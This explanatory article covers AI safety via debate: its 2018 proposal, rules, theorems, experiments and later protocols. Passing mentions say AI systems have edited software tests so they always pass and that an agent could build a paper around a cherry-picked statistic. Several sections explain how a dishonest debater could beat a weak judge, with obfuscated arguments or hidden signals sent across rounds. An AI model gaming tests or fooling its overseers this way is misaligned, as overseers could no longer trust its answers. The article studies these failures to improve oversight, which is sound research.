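# What AI safety via debate must keep for the agenda to survive

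## How is a debate between two AIs supposed to reward honesty?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI in which two systems answer the same question and then argue over their answers before a judge who knows less, or reasons less well, than they do. The judge's verdict is the reward from which both systems learn. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, because lying should be harder in this game than refuting a lie. If so, a system that learns only to win arguments would also learn to give true answers, including answers that no person could have checked alone.

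### Rewarding what one cannot judge

Much of AI training works by reward. A system produces an answer or action, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a person does the scoring, the method works only as far as that person can tell good behaviour from bad.

Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and the robot can learn by imitation. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip, but most people recognise a good one, so they can still reward the robot for doing it well. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so somebody has to point them out. That criticism may also be wrong, so somebody has to check it, and so on.

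A trainer who ignores this difficulty ends up rewarding whatever looks right. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying for each answer according to how good it looks to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. It also cites an agent that learned the wrong behaviour in a 3D simulator because the behaviour looked right in the 2D video clip that the human evaluator watched.

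More recent examples are closer to the work AI systems now do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Nobody would have thought to forbid this in the instructions, and even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly. In software engineering, where automatic tests determine the reward, systems have edited the tests so that they always pass.

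Stronger optimisation makes a weak judge less reliable. Irving explained this to 80,000 Hours in 2026 using the board game Go. A program that trains for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A human evaluator whose skill stays fixed while the system improves is in the same position as the fixed-strength opponent.

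Scalable oversight is the search for ways to reward AI systems correctly on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, and debate is one such method. Irving recalled how he came to it in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had imagined training one module to explain a system's answers and another to explain the explanations, but the pile of modules struck him as ridiculous. Then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed how much a machine could gain from search in a competitive game. If the first module instead looked for flaws in the answer, and the second for flaws in the first one's criticisms, the two would be players in a contest, which machine learning already handled well.

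### The rules of the 2018 game

The simplest version of the game has two debaters, a human judge and five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each debater's training pushes it to maximise its own chance of winning.

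The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. In the announcement of OpenAI's paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving compared the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses. The jurors could not have produced the testimony themselves, but they may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

The debate in the fifth step is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Each debater therefore gains by exposing the other's falsehoods. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but the trainer has no independent definition of honesty to score against, so they saw that two debaters with a shared reward could settle on the same consistent falsehood and both receive it.

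In the second step, each debater picks the answer it will defend, whereas in school and courtroom debates someone else often assigns the sides. If the trainer assigned one debater to fool the judge, the trainer would need to know already which answers are false, which is the knowledge that is missing, and would also be training a system to deceive. Free choice avoids both problems. It also means that a debater with a weak answer could have given the better answer it now has to attack. Experimenters sometimes assign one side to lie, as a test on questions whose answers they know. If the honest side beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater free to choose should come to prefer it.

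### Alaska or Bali

The 2018 paper illustrates the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The debaters are Alice and Bob, and the judge is the person planning the trip.

Alice answers "Alaska." The judge cannot tell from this alone whether a better destination exists. Bob answers "Bali." The judge now favours Bali because it sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate ended here. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport and switches to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali.

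The judge's opinion has changed twice since Bob first named Bali, and the judge may have felt sure each time, so the judge's certainty does not end the debate. After Bob's first move, the judge had forgotten about passports, and after Alice's reply, the judge did not know about the expedited service. The debate ends when a debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. Alice might still argue that the expedited service costs too much. Bob might answer, in a variation that Beth Barnes offered in an interview with Filan (2021), that the fee is smaller than the extra cost of a flight to the rival destination.

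However, Alice may not change her answer. If she responds to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination of all, because she answered Alaska and Bali beat it. This rule would be absurd between friends, who learn from each other as they talk, but it has a purpose in training. If the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, Bob can win whenever Alice opens with anything but the best one, by naming a better one. Over many debates, these losses teach Alice to open with the best destination.

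### One path through the tree

That exchange left out many relevant points, including Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and the month of the trip. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points, replies and replies to replies as a tree that branches at every move. The whole tree is the full reason for the right answer, but it is far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one path from the trunk to a single leaf.

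One line of argument in a debate can stand for the rest because an opponent chooses it. When Alice supports her answer with several claims, Bob attacks only the one he thinks most likely to fail, then the weakest part of her defence of it, and continues until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. If Alice's position holds at the point a capable opponent picked as the weakest, the judge has some reason to trust the parts that nobody discussed. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game between two Go professionals can count the score at the end and form a fair idea of which player is better, without understanding the moves.

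*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical case. One AI system writes a large change to a computer program, and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system traces the function step by step and defends the result. The reviewer then points to one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library behaves differently. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can quickly check which version is in use without having read the rest of the code.

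How much one path shows about the whole tree depends on how well the opponent searched. Barnes told Filan that a transcript in which one side wins is evidence for that side's answer only if the other side raised the criticisms that mattered. Two careless debaters could argue about passports and never mention a much worse problem. The 2018 proposal therefore relies on long training, during which a debater that overlooks good criticisms keeps losing to one that finds them.

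### What happens after training

In the 2018 design, the user can stop at the second step once training is over, taking the system's answer without a debate. This makes sense if the training has worked, because a debater can win regularly only by opening with answers that survive attack, so the arguments have already shaped its choice of answer.

Stopping there takes the least work, but Irving described two stronger options to the Future of Life Institute. The system can debate itself a thousand times, with a trained model as judge, to find which answer tends to win. Or the user can judge a few debates and learn which answer won and why. Later designs rely more on debate after training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has the two systems keep debating after training, without any human verdict, and accepts the first system's output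 unless the second points out a flaw.

Training also requires the model judge, because people do not have time to read every debate. Irving and colleagues proposed having people judge some debates and training a separate model to predict their verdicts on the rest. This saves effort only if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Otherwise that model would have to be as capable as the debaters, and training it would pose the original problem again.

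### Some terms from games and proofs

In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to become superhuman at Go and chess. At first both copies of a debater argue badly, and either can win by arguing slightly better. As one improves, so does the opponent it has to beat. Self-play also keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater could get away with lies that its opponent can't refute.

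An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing. Suppose that Alaska is the best destination, that both debaters answer Alaska, and that each could refute any other choice. If Alice or Bob alone switched to Bali, they would lose more often, so neither switches. Training that goes well moves the debaters towards an equilibrium, so the trainer needs rules under which the debaters are honest at equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that this still hold when the debaters have realistic limits on their computing power.

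A debater with such limits is a bounded debater, and every real model is one. In a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, an unbounded debater could examine every line and find the error, while a bounded debater can examine only some of the lines and may miss it. Much of the early theory assumed unbounded debaters because they are simpler to reason about.

The remaining two terms, completeness and soundness, come from the theory of proofs and describe the protocol, or rules, of the debate. Completeness means that a debater can successfully defend a true answer. If an expedited passport really takes two weeks, Bob should have a way to win that point whatever Alice says. Soundness means that a debater does not benefit from giving a false answer. If the passport really takes two months, Alice should have a way to beat Bob's claim, however cleverly he argues.

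Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify both properties in their 2023 paper. When the answer is yes, the debater who honestly argues for it must convince the judge with at least some fixed probability above one half. When the answer is no, a debater who argues for yes against an honest opponent must succeed with at most some fixed probability below one half. Both conditions must hold against every possible opponent of the honest debater, including one with unlimited computing power. A protocol needs both because a judge who rejected every answer would never reward a false one but would be useless.

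### The main works

Irving and colleagues published the proposal in 2018. In 2019 and 2020 a group at OpenAI tested it with human debaters and reported the work in Barnes and colleagues' *Writeup*, then in a sequel, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly efficient debate in 2023. Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025, is the work of the same three with Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun. Chen, Li and Xun later found and repaired an error in its main theorem, and the corrected version is dated 23 July 2026. Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen followed it with a further protocol in October 2026.

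## Which claim is the core, and which assumptions only support it?

Since 2018, researchers have changed the rules of debate, the theorems about it and the assumptions behind those theorems, but they still call it debate. Whether it is still the same proposal depends on which parts can change without turning it into a different one. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos drew on the history of physics to develop terms for this kind of question.

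### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, argued that important science rarely works like the hypothesis that all swans are white, which a single black swan refutes. Newton's followers worked within what Lakatos called a research programme. Its hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses.

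The core predicts little by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos*, nobody can work out what will appear in the night sky from Newton's laws alone. An astronomer also needs the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. If the core and the auxiliary hypotheses together imply an observation that does not occur, then the core or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false, but logic alone does not show which. Newtonians kept the core and revised the auxiliary hypotheses. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, they checked how the atmosphere bends light, or looked for an unknown planet whose gravity might be pulling it off course.

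Anyone could defend any theory for ever in this way, so Lakatos also needed to distinguish good revisions from bad ones. In a progressive programme, revisions predict facts that nobody expected, and some of those predictions come true. Halley observed a short stretch of a comet's path, used Newton's theory to calculate that the comet would return in seventy-two years, and was right. In a degenerating programme, revisions only account for failures that have already happened. Lakatos gave the example of Marxists, who had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society and, when it came in Russia, added a theory to explain why. He still advised patience with young programmes, which may need decades before they predict anything successfully.

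Many of the revisions to debate are theorems, so Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics is relevant too. He studied Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals two. The formula fails for a picture frame because it has a hole through it. A mathematician can respond by restricting the theorem to solids without holes, which makes it true but narrower. A theorist can rescue a result about debate in the same way, by adding a condition on the questions it covers, but the narrower result is worth having only if enough important questions meet that condition.

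### The central claim and the hopes attached to it

Irving and colleagues wrote that debate's usefulness for alignment rests on a central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They added that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Lakatos's scientists decide in advance to shield their hard core from refutation, but nobody should want to shield a safety method that way. The central claim is the hard core of debate only in the looser sense that anyone who drops it has moved to a different proposal. One such proposal is amplification, in which a person splits a question into subquestions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. Its basic form depends on lying being harder than *questioning* a lie, with a human asking the questions.

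Irving and colleagues hoped that if the central claim holds, three other things would too. First, at every equilibrium, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details that the other missed. Second, ordinary training methods would be able to find something close to an equilibrium and keep the debaters there. Third, debaters at equilibrium would be about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures.

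None of these assumptions follows from the claim alone. The hope about capability also has a different role from the other two. If debate produced honest but weak systems, the case for its honesty would still hold, but developers might well choose something stronger and less safe.

### What "harder" could mean

The word "harder" in the central claim could mean at least three things. It could mean that lies convince the judge less often than refutations do, that finding a refutation takes no more computation than building the lie, or that a debater who lies gets a lower payoff at equilibrium than one who is honest.

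The persuasion reading is the easiest to test, and experimenters often adopt it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which studies language models arguing for and against their own beliefs, takes the claim to be that lying *convincingly* is harder than refuting a lie. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but evaluators who compared arguments in pairs rated those against the models' beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The study also distinguishes lying from being wrong, since a liar must believe the statement is false. For oversight, debate needs to expose both, because a sincere mistake can mislead the judge just as badly.

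Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in presenting doubly efficient debate, took the central claim to be that the honest strategy should defeat every dishonest one, however powerful the dishonest debater is. They listed a separate requirement that limits how much computing power the honest strategy needs.

A small example shows how much the readings can differ. Alice builds a machine with a lamp and 100 switches. She secretly chooses one setting of the switches and wires the machine so that only that setting lights the lamp, but she tells the judge that no setting does. Bob could refute her by naming that setting, which the judge could check by flipping the switches. But if the wiring gives him no clue, he may have to try as many as 2^100 settings (about 10^30), which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion settings a second.

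With unlimited computing power, Bob finds the setting at once, so this lie gains Alice nothing at equilibrium. If Bob is a bounded debater, he never finds it, and a trusting judge believes Alice. Alice needs little computation to build the lie, and the refutation is short, but Bob can't feasibly find it. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described cause a similar problem in ordinary reasoning. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the pattern as a dishonest strategy that takes little computation but forces an honest opponent to do a lot.

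The persuasion reading can hold even in this case. A judge who has heard of such machines may refuse to believe anything Alice says about them, so her lie doesn't convince the judge, although Bob still can't refute it.

Persuasion and payoffs also differ because payoffs depend on the best available lie rather than the average one. Suppose ninety-nine lies out of a hundred fail and the last one always works. Lies are then unconvincing on average, but training makes whatever wins more common, so a well-trained debater tells the one that works.

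Training acts on payoffs, so the case for honesty depends on the payoff reading holding for bounded debaters. Persuasion and computation matter because they affect who wins. In a stronger form of the payoff reading, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues argue that training can reach such an outcome more stably than the weaker kind of equilibrium that some debate protocols rely on.

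### Why truths must be defensible too

The suspicious judge in the last example would also disbelieve Alice if her machine really had no setting that lit the lamp, so she would gain nothing by telling the truth. The central claim doesn't rule this out, because it is only about what happens to lies.

Suppose Bob attacks whatever Alice answers, and defeats her lies with probability *p* and her true answers with probability *q*. Alice wins a fraction 1 − *p* of her debates when she lies and 1 − *q* when she is honest, so honesty wins more often only if *q* is smaller than *p*. If both are 0.8, Alice has no reason to prefer the truth. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, she wins twice as often by lying, even though Bob defeats four out of five of her lies.

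Bob may be able to attack a true statement without lying, in which case the central claim doesn't cover the attack. A commenter discussing the paper by Irving and colleagues on the forum LessWrong imagined Alice supporting her answer with many weak pieces of evidence and honestly stating her confidence in each. Since she has limited time, she will be somewhat overconfident about as often as she is underconfident. Bob can pick half of the points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the one where she was most overconfident. Alice then loses, even though everything Bob says may be true. A coauthor of the paper replied that he was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

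The answer has another weakness. When Alice refutes a false attack, her refutation is a new true statement, which Bob can attack in turn. If he can always do so convincingly, whoever speaks last wins. Honest play can win reliably only if the debate reaches a true statement that Bob cannot attack convincingly.

Irving and colleagues addressed one version of this problem in discussing questions that are too hard to answer. They wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, so that hard questions would not produce confident nonsense. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. If this claim always won, no true answer could win, and debate would be useless. So they required the debater to argue successfully that ignorance is justified. Her opponent Bob can defeat her claim by showing an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska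 offsets.

The core claim is therefore that debaters with realistic computing power can both refute lies and defend truths before the actual judge. In the theory of debate protocols, the first ability corresponds to soundness and the second to completeness.

Even together, the two halves secure only the answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for reasons of its own. A travel adviser might be right about Bali and still pick the true arguments that also favour a particular airline. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a probability at each step and shifts it slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter. Small shifts do not change who wins, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This does not refute the core,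 but it means that honesty about the question is not enough to show that a system is safe.

### Demski's alternative

Most theories of debate rely on some form of factored cognition, the hypothesis that a hard question breaks down into smaller ones that a person can judge. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski tried to do without it. If he was right, factored cognition is a supporting assumption that debate could drop, not part of its core.

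In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah stated the version of the hypothesis that debate normally needs. Every question with a correct answer must have a tree of subquestions where a person can check the answers at the bottom directly, and can check each higher answer by assuming that the ones below it are correct. The debaters have to find this tree, so the person doesn't need to.

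Demski started instead from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome violates someone's values, it is possible to explain to that person why. Demski called such an explanation a defeater and assumed that every bad argument has one. A defeater can itself be a bad argument, in which case it has a defeater too. He asked what it would even mean for an argument to be bad in a way that no one could explain. A commenter replied that a describable flaw is not enough, because the judge must also see that the description fits the argument.

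Demski also changed the payoffs to make conceding a better choice than bluffing. Under ordinary zero-sum scoring, a debater who has run out of honest replies may as well bluff, since it is losing anyway. Under Demski's scoring, a debater gains one point for an apparently decisive objection and loses two when its opponent makes one. In his example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks two AIs what to do with it. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. Each AI has made one apparently decisive objection, so each finishes with minus one.

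Shah pointed out that the heavier penalty could also silence honest critics. A debater who hears a lie may not object, for fear that the liar will answer with another convincing lie. His more basic objection was that if every argument, including every honest one, has a convincing defeater, then no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. The players see only statements and convincing replies, and nothing in the game distinguishes the honest statements from the rest.

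Demski conceded that his payoffs helped only under rather strange assumptions. He still did not want to assume that some honest arguments have no convincing reply, because people may be so easy to fool that a clever opponent could always find one. He preferred to assume that such replies are harder to find than honest ones. But he recognised that honesty would then depend on training stopping or settling before the debaters find the best lies, because at a true equilibrium they have already found them. He thought it would be hard to be confident that training would end in time, and said that working through the argument had somewhat reduced his belief in debate.

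Demski's proposal works without factored cognition, but it can settle fewer questions. His judge evaluates each statement on its merits and does not trust a large claim merely because the opponent did not challenge it. Such a judge can approve a delivery route by adding up the distances, but cannot approve an answer whose full justification is too long to read. The proposal also still needs both halves of the core claim, that lies can be refuted and that truths can be defended. Demski assumed the first, and Shah showed that the proposal lacked the second.

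The discussion also clarified that a debater need not be able to defend every truth. Demski asked what Plato ate two days before meeting Socrates. Even if it was fish, no argument could establish this now, so a debater who answers "fish" deserves to lose. An honest debater would defend the claim that nobody can know what Plato ate.

### The supporting assumptions

These distinctions matter in practice because researchers have begun to build safety arguments on debate. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that relies mainly on theory about training, whereas earlier sketches relied on test results. Such an argument is only as good as the theory's assumptions, which fall into five groups.

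The most obvious assumptions are about the judge. In the 2018 theory, the judge has limited powers but never makes a mistake. Real people have belief bias, a tendency to judge an argument by their prior beliefs rather than its logic. Irving and colleagues suggested remedies including a majority vote of judges, more weight for the better judges, and training. They also thought it might be enough to know which questions people judge badly.

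Other assumptions concern the rules. These include factored cognition, when the rules tell debaters to split their claims, and the rule that one flaw is enough to defeat an argument. School debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponents' points unanswered, but an AI debater needs to refute only one. A judge may find this unnatural and keep believing a moving argument after the opponent has shown that another part of the same case is misleading. Debaters also cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin, and the rules must ensure that any evidence shown is genuine.

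The early theory also treated computing power as unlimited. In practice, an AI may be able to carry out and check a computation that it can't spell out for a person. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version a human can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short.

Debaters must also be evenly matched, and self-play does not remove every difference between them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the second to speak had a significant advantage when debaters took turns. Alice might also run a long computation before the debate and lie about the result, knowing that Bob has no time to repeat it. Irving and colleagues considered letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute".

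The last group of assumptions concerns training. Real training gets debaters near an equilibrium at best, and they might behave differently there than they would at the equilibrium itself. Training might also cycle. Once both debaters are honest, neither practices exposing lies, so one can start lying again and win for a while. Adding earlier versions of the debaters as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

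### A test for what is essential

One question separates an auxiliary assumption from the core: if this assumption fails, can anyone rebuild the case for honesty without it?

The assumption that speaking order does not matter is auxiliary. If the second speaker has an advantage, the trainer can hold each debate twice with the order reversed and have the judge compare the debaters' overall performance. This doubles the judge's work, but the reason for expecting honesty to win stays the same. The assumption that truths can be defended is not auxiliary. If liars have a convincing reply to every honest argument, then by Shah's reasoning no change in the scoring can single out honesty. Training might still never find those replies, but the game itself would no longer favour honesty.

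The judge falls somewhere between these cases. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, *p* and *q* are equal and neither debater has a reason to be honest. Some ability to tell a good reply from a bad one is therefore part of the core, but debate may not need an infallible judge.

Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating revisions adds the demand that a revision predict something new. If a protocol fails on some questions, a theorist can protect the theorem by excluding exactly those questions, just as Euler's formula can be protected by no longer counting picture frames as polyhedra. The revision is progressive if it also predicts something new, for example that bounded debaters will argue honestly on a kind of question that earlier protocols could not handle. A proof can give researchers reason to expect this, but only experiments with trained debaters can confirm it.

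## What did the first theorem and the first experiment show?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues supported the central claim with a theorem about ideal debaters and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The theorem belongs to complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

### P, NP and PSPACE

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. It belongs to the class P if some algorithm can answer every question in the family in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Testing whether a number is prime is in P. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes up to 2^*n* steps, which is not polynomial, because each extra switch doubles the work.

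NP is the class of problems for which a judge, given suitable evidence, can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time. An example is whether any setting of the 100 switches on Alice's machine lights the lamp, provided she hands over the wiring diagram. Such a setting may be hard to find, but the judge can check one by tracing the wires.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can reuse its memory, so it can go through all 2^100 settings while storing only the current one. PSPACE therefore includes everything in P and NP. It also includes many questions about games. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns setting the switches, and Alice wants the lamp on while Bob wants it off. Can Alice always light it? Naming one setting that works doesn't answer this, because Bob may set his switches differently.

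Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) describes this as widely believed but says there has been little progress on it. Whether P and NP differ is also open. AI systems proved an algebraic analogue in November 2026, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still called P≠NP itself a conjecture. If P and PSPACE were equal, a polynomial-time judge could answer every PSPACE question without debaters.

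### The theorem

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no.

If nobody argues, *H* answers alone and can handle the problems in P. If Alice may supply one piece of evidence *x*, the answer is yes when there exists an *x* that makes *H* output 1, which covers NP. If Bob may then reply with *y*, the answer is yes when there exists an *x* such that, for all *y*, *H* outputs 1. Each further turn adds a "there exists" (∃) for Alice or a "for all" (∀) for Bob. A debate of *n* turns corresponds to the formula

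∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ : H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

The order of turns matters. Suppose Alice and Bob each set one switch, and a lamp lights when the switches match. Alice can always light the lamp if she moves second, but Bob can always keep it dark if she moves first.

The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play, in a debate of polynomial length, gives the right answer. The proof is short because it relies mostly on a textbook result, that for every problem in PSPACE there is a formula of this kind that is true exactly when the answer is yes. The debater with the right answer can then always win. If the formula is true, Alice has an opening move that keeps the rest of it true whatever Bob replies, then another such move, and so on until *H* outputs 1. If the formula is false, Bob has a reply to each of her moves that keeps it false,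 and *H* outputs 0.

A protocol for checking long computations gives some intuition for why so few turns are enough. Suppose Alice claims to know the state of a machine after 2^*n* steps. She must also give its state at the halfway point. If her final state is wrong, she must be wrong about how the machine gets from start to end of at least one half, and Bob picks that half. She then gives the state in the middle of it, and Bob picks again. After *n* rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

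The judge doesn't even need to read the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that for any problem such debates can decide, there is a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For example, if a circuit of about a million logic gates can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate where she made an error. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and three more for its value and its two inputs.

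### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem with the problem of counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). If Alice says there are seven, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false figure, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her figures for the two halves | True figures | Bob picks |
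|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is left with the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but then she would have had to defend a different false claim. If she had said six and given the true figures throughout, Bob would have had no false figure to pick, and she would have won.

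Doubling the range adds one halving, so a debate about 2^*n* numbers takes *n* halvings. For all numbers of up to 200 bits, the judge has to follow 200 halvings, do some addition and test one number. The fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cited would need roughly 2^100 steps for the same range, about as many as there are settings of Alice's 100 switches.

The debaters still have to do the counting. Bob can tell which figure is false only if he knows the true one. Suppose Alice knows all the true figures and adds one prime to a single half each time, while Bob can't count primes and picks halves at random. In the small example, he ends up at 15 in one debate out of 16. With 200 halvings, he almost never finds the error. If neither of them can count, even the true total doesn't help Alice, because she can't give the true figures for the halves.

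### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem therefore requires debaters who have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and a judge who applies *H* without error. No one can write down a person's judgement as an algorithm like *H*, so later theorists replaced *H* with a human-judgement oracle.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They argued that, at least in theory, the debaters' abilities and training, rather than the judge's weakness, would limit what debate can achieve. They also noted that amplification, in which a person combines an AI's answers to subquestions, corresponds to another definition of PSPACE. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer debate to amplification.

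Even with ideal debaters, the halving method can struggle when a computation involves chance. Suppose a simulation includes a coin toss at every step, and Alice reports 100 heads in a row. Bob can't point to a false step, because any single toss could have come up heads. Yet the probability of the whole run is 1 in 2^100. The theorem still holds, since the question can specify the random numbers in advance. But Irving and colleagues thought real systems probably couldn't learn to play that version, especially when small changes have large effects.

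The theorem also doesn't show whether refuting a lie takes no more computation than building it. If Alice's answer is false, Bob has a winning reply at every turn, and with unlimited computation he always finds it. The theorem would hold even if lies took almost no computation to build and every refutation took trillions of years to find.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised the same problem with the early theory, including the work on cross-examination, a later rule that extends debate to a larger class of problems called NEXP. That theory left open whether real models could carry out the honest strategy, and whether a dishonest debater would have the advantage when computing power is limited.

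### Six pixels of a digit

The experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, each of which had to be part of the written digit. After four or six pixels, the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better.

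The judge was a neural network already trained to recognise digits from four or six random pixels of this kind. The debaters needed no training because a search program with full access to the judge's network chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations.

In the main version, the liar had to commit to one wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed. The researchers played one game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit, and won if the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong.

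| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar does not commit | Honest wins, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate made the judge more accurate in every case, but making the liar commit to one digit accounted for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. When the liar commits to an 8, the honest debater can choose pixels that rule out an 8. Without commitment, the same two or three pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits, and the liar can adapt to whatever is revealed. The rule that Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii in the middle of a debate also prevents this kind of adaptation. Such rules are auxiliary assumptions, but the honest debater's advantage can depend heavily on them.

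Most of the lies that worked were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the ban on revealing background pixels was probably the cause. If the rules had allowed it, an honest debater could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment leaves much of the central claim untested because the debaters could not misreport the pixels they revealed. A dishonest debater could select misleading pixels, but its only false statement was the digit it named at the start, so its opponent never had to refute an invented supporting claim. Both debaters also used the same search on a small image, so the test did not include lies that are easy to construct but hard to refute.

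The judge in the experiment was a network trained on correctly labeled images and then kept fixed, so the result shows little about how people would judge arguments in words, where prior beliefs or a persuasive style may sway them. Because a search program chose the moves, the experiment also could not show whether training would make debaters honest or keep them honest.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a game with more room for lying. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who cannot see it. They may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar might reply that it is a blade of grass beside a dog. But grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar has to explain that too, and the argument continues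 until they disagree about a single pixel. In informal games, the honest player usually won, and lying was extremely difficult for players who knew the game. The researchers reported no win rates and left a formal test for later.

### When the truth takes too long to defend

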